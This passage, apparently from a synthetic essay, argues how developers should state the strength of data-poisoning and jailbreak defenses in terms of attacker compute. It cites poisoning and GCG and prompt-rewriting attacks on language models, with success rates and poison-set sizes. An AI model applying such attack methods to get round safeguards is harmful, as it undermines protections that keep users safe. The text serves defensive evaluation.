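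If someone later breaks the defense with 100 runs under the same conditions, the first sentence no longer describes what an attacker can do for that money, but it still does if the break takes 5,000 runs. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to attacks outside a stated threat model, which may be important discoveries but do not count as breaking the defense.

The claim should name the attacks tried, because "not broken by attacks using up to 240 runs" could seem to cover every attack within that budget, when the developer tried only one kind. It should also give the number of victims. Two successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the 30 victims share only ten poisons.

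Some published claims become much weaker when reworded this way. The EPIC paper calls an adaptive attack "prohibitive" but doesn't try one, so its X for adaptive attacks is zero. Geiping and colleagues tested an attacker with a matching surrogate against their defense, which slows training about sixteenfold. Their success rate of zero becomes "not broken in 20 trials on CIFAR-10 by gradient matching that used the compute of about 16 victim-scale runs", which is still a real result but a much narrower one.

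Extending a flat curve beyond its last point is risky, as the results for Muhamed and colleagues' smallest model show. With random search, success leveled off at around 45%, and more runs hardly helped. That limit applied only to random search, and their scorer achieved a much higher success rate.

The curves for two defenses can also cross, so that the better defense depends on the attacker's compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a model with a version that had extra safety training, using an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The attack did better against the version with extra training when it had little compute, but better against the original when it had more. A developer who compared two poisoning defenses at ten runs could likewise choose the one that is worse at a thousand.

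A curve may be flat because the attack has a bug. *AdversariaLLM* corrected how earlier tools split text into tokens, and GCG's success rate rose by up to 28% on some models. Poisoning code can have similar mistakes in many places, and a defender has little incentive to look for them. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the attacker's task easier until success reaches 100%. In poisoning, this could mean switching off the defense or allowing far more poison. If the attack still fails, its code probably has a bug.

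A curve measured at one poison budget also may not hold at another. Muhamed and colleagues built poison sets by adding one example at a time. In one test, their best set of two examples never worked, but their best set of three worked 33% of the time and their best set of four worked 76% of the time. A developer who had tested only two examples would not have seen that adding more could make the attack work.

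To claim that a defense holds beyond X, a developer would need several different attacks whose success levels off well below X, and an explanation of why more compute stops helping. Friendly Noise might have such an explanation if few innocent-looking poisons can survive that much noise. Extending the claim to a larger victim takes separate evidence from defended models of several sizes. Without it, a result of 240 runs on the $10 classifier shows only that attacks costing $2,400 failed. No experiment has tested the $24 billion figure for the large model, which comes from multiplying 240 by $100 million.
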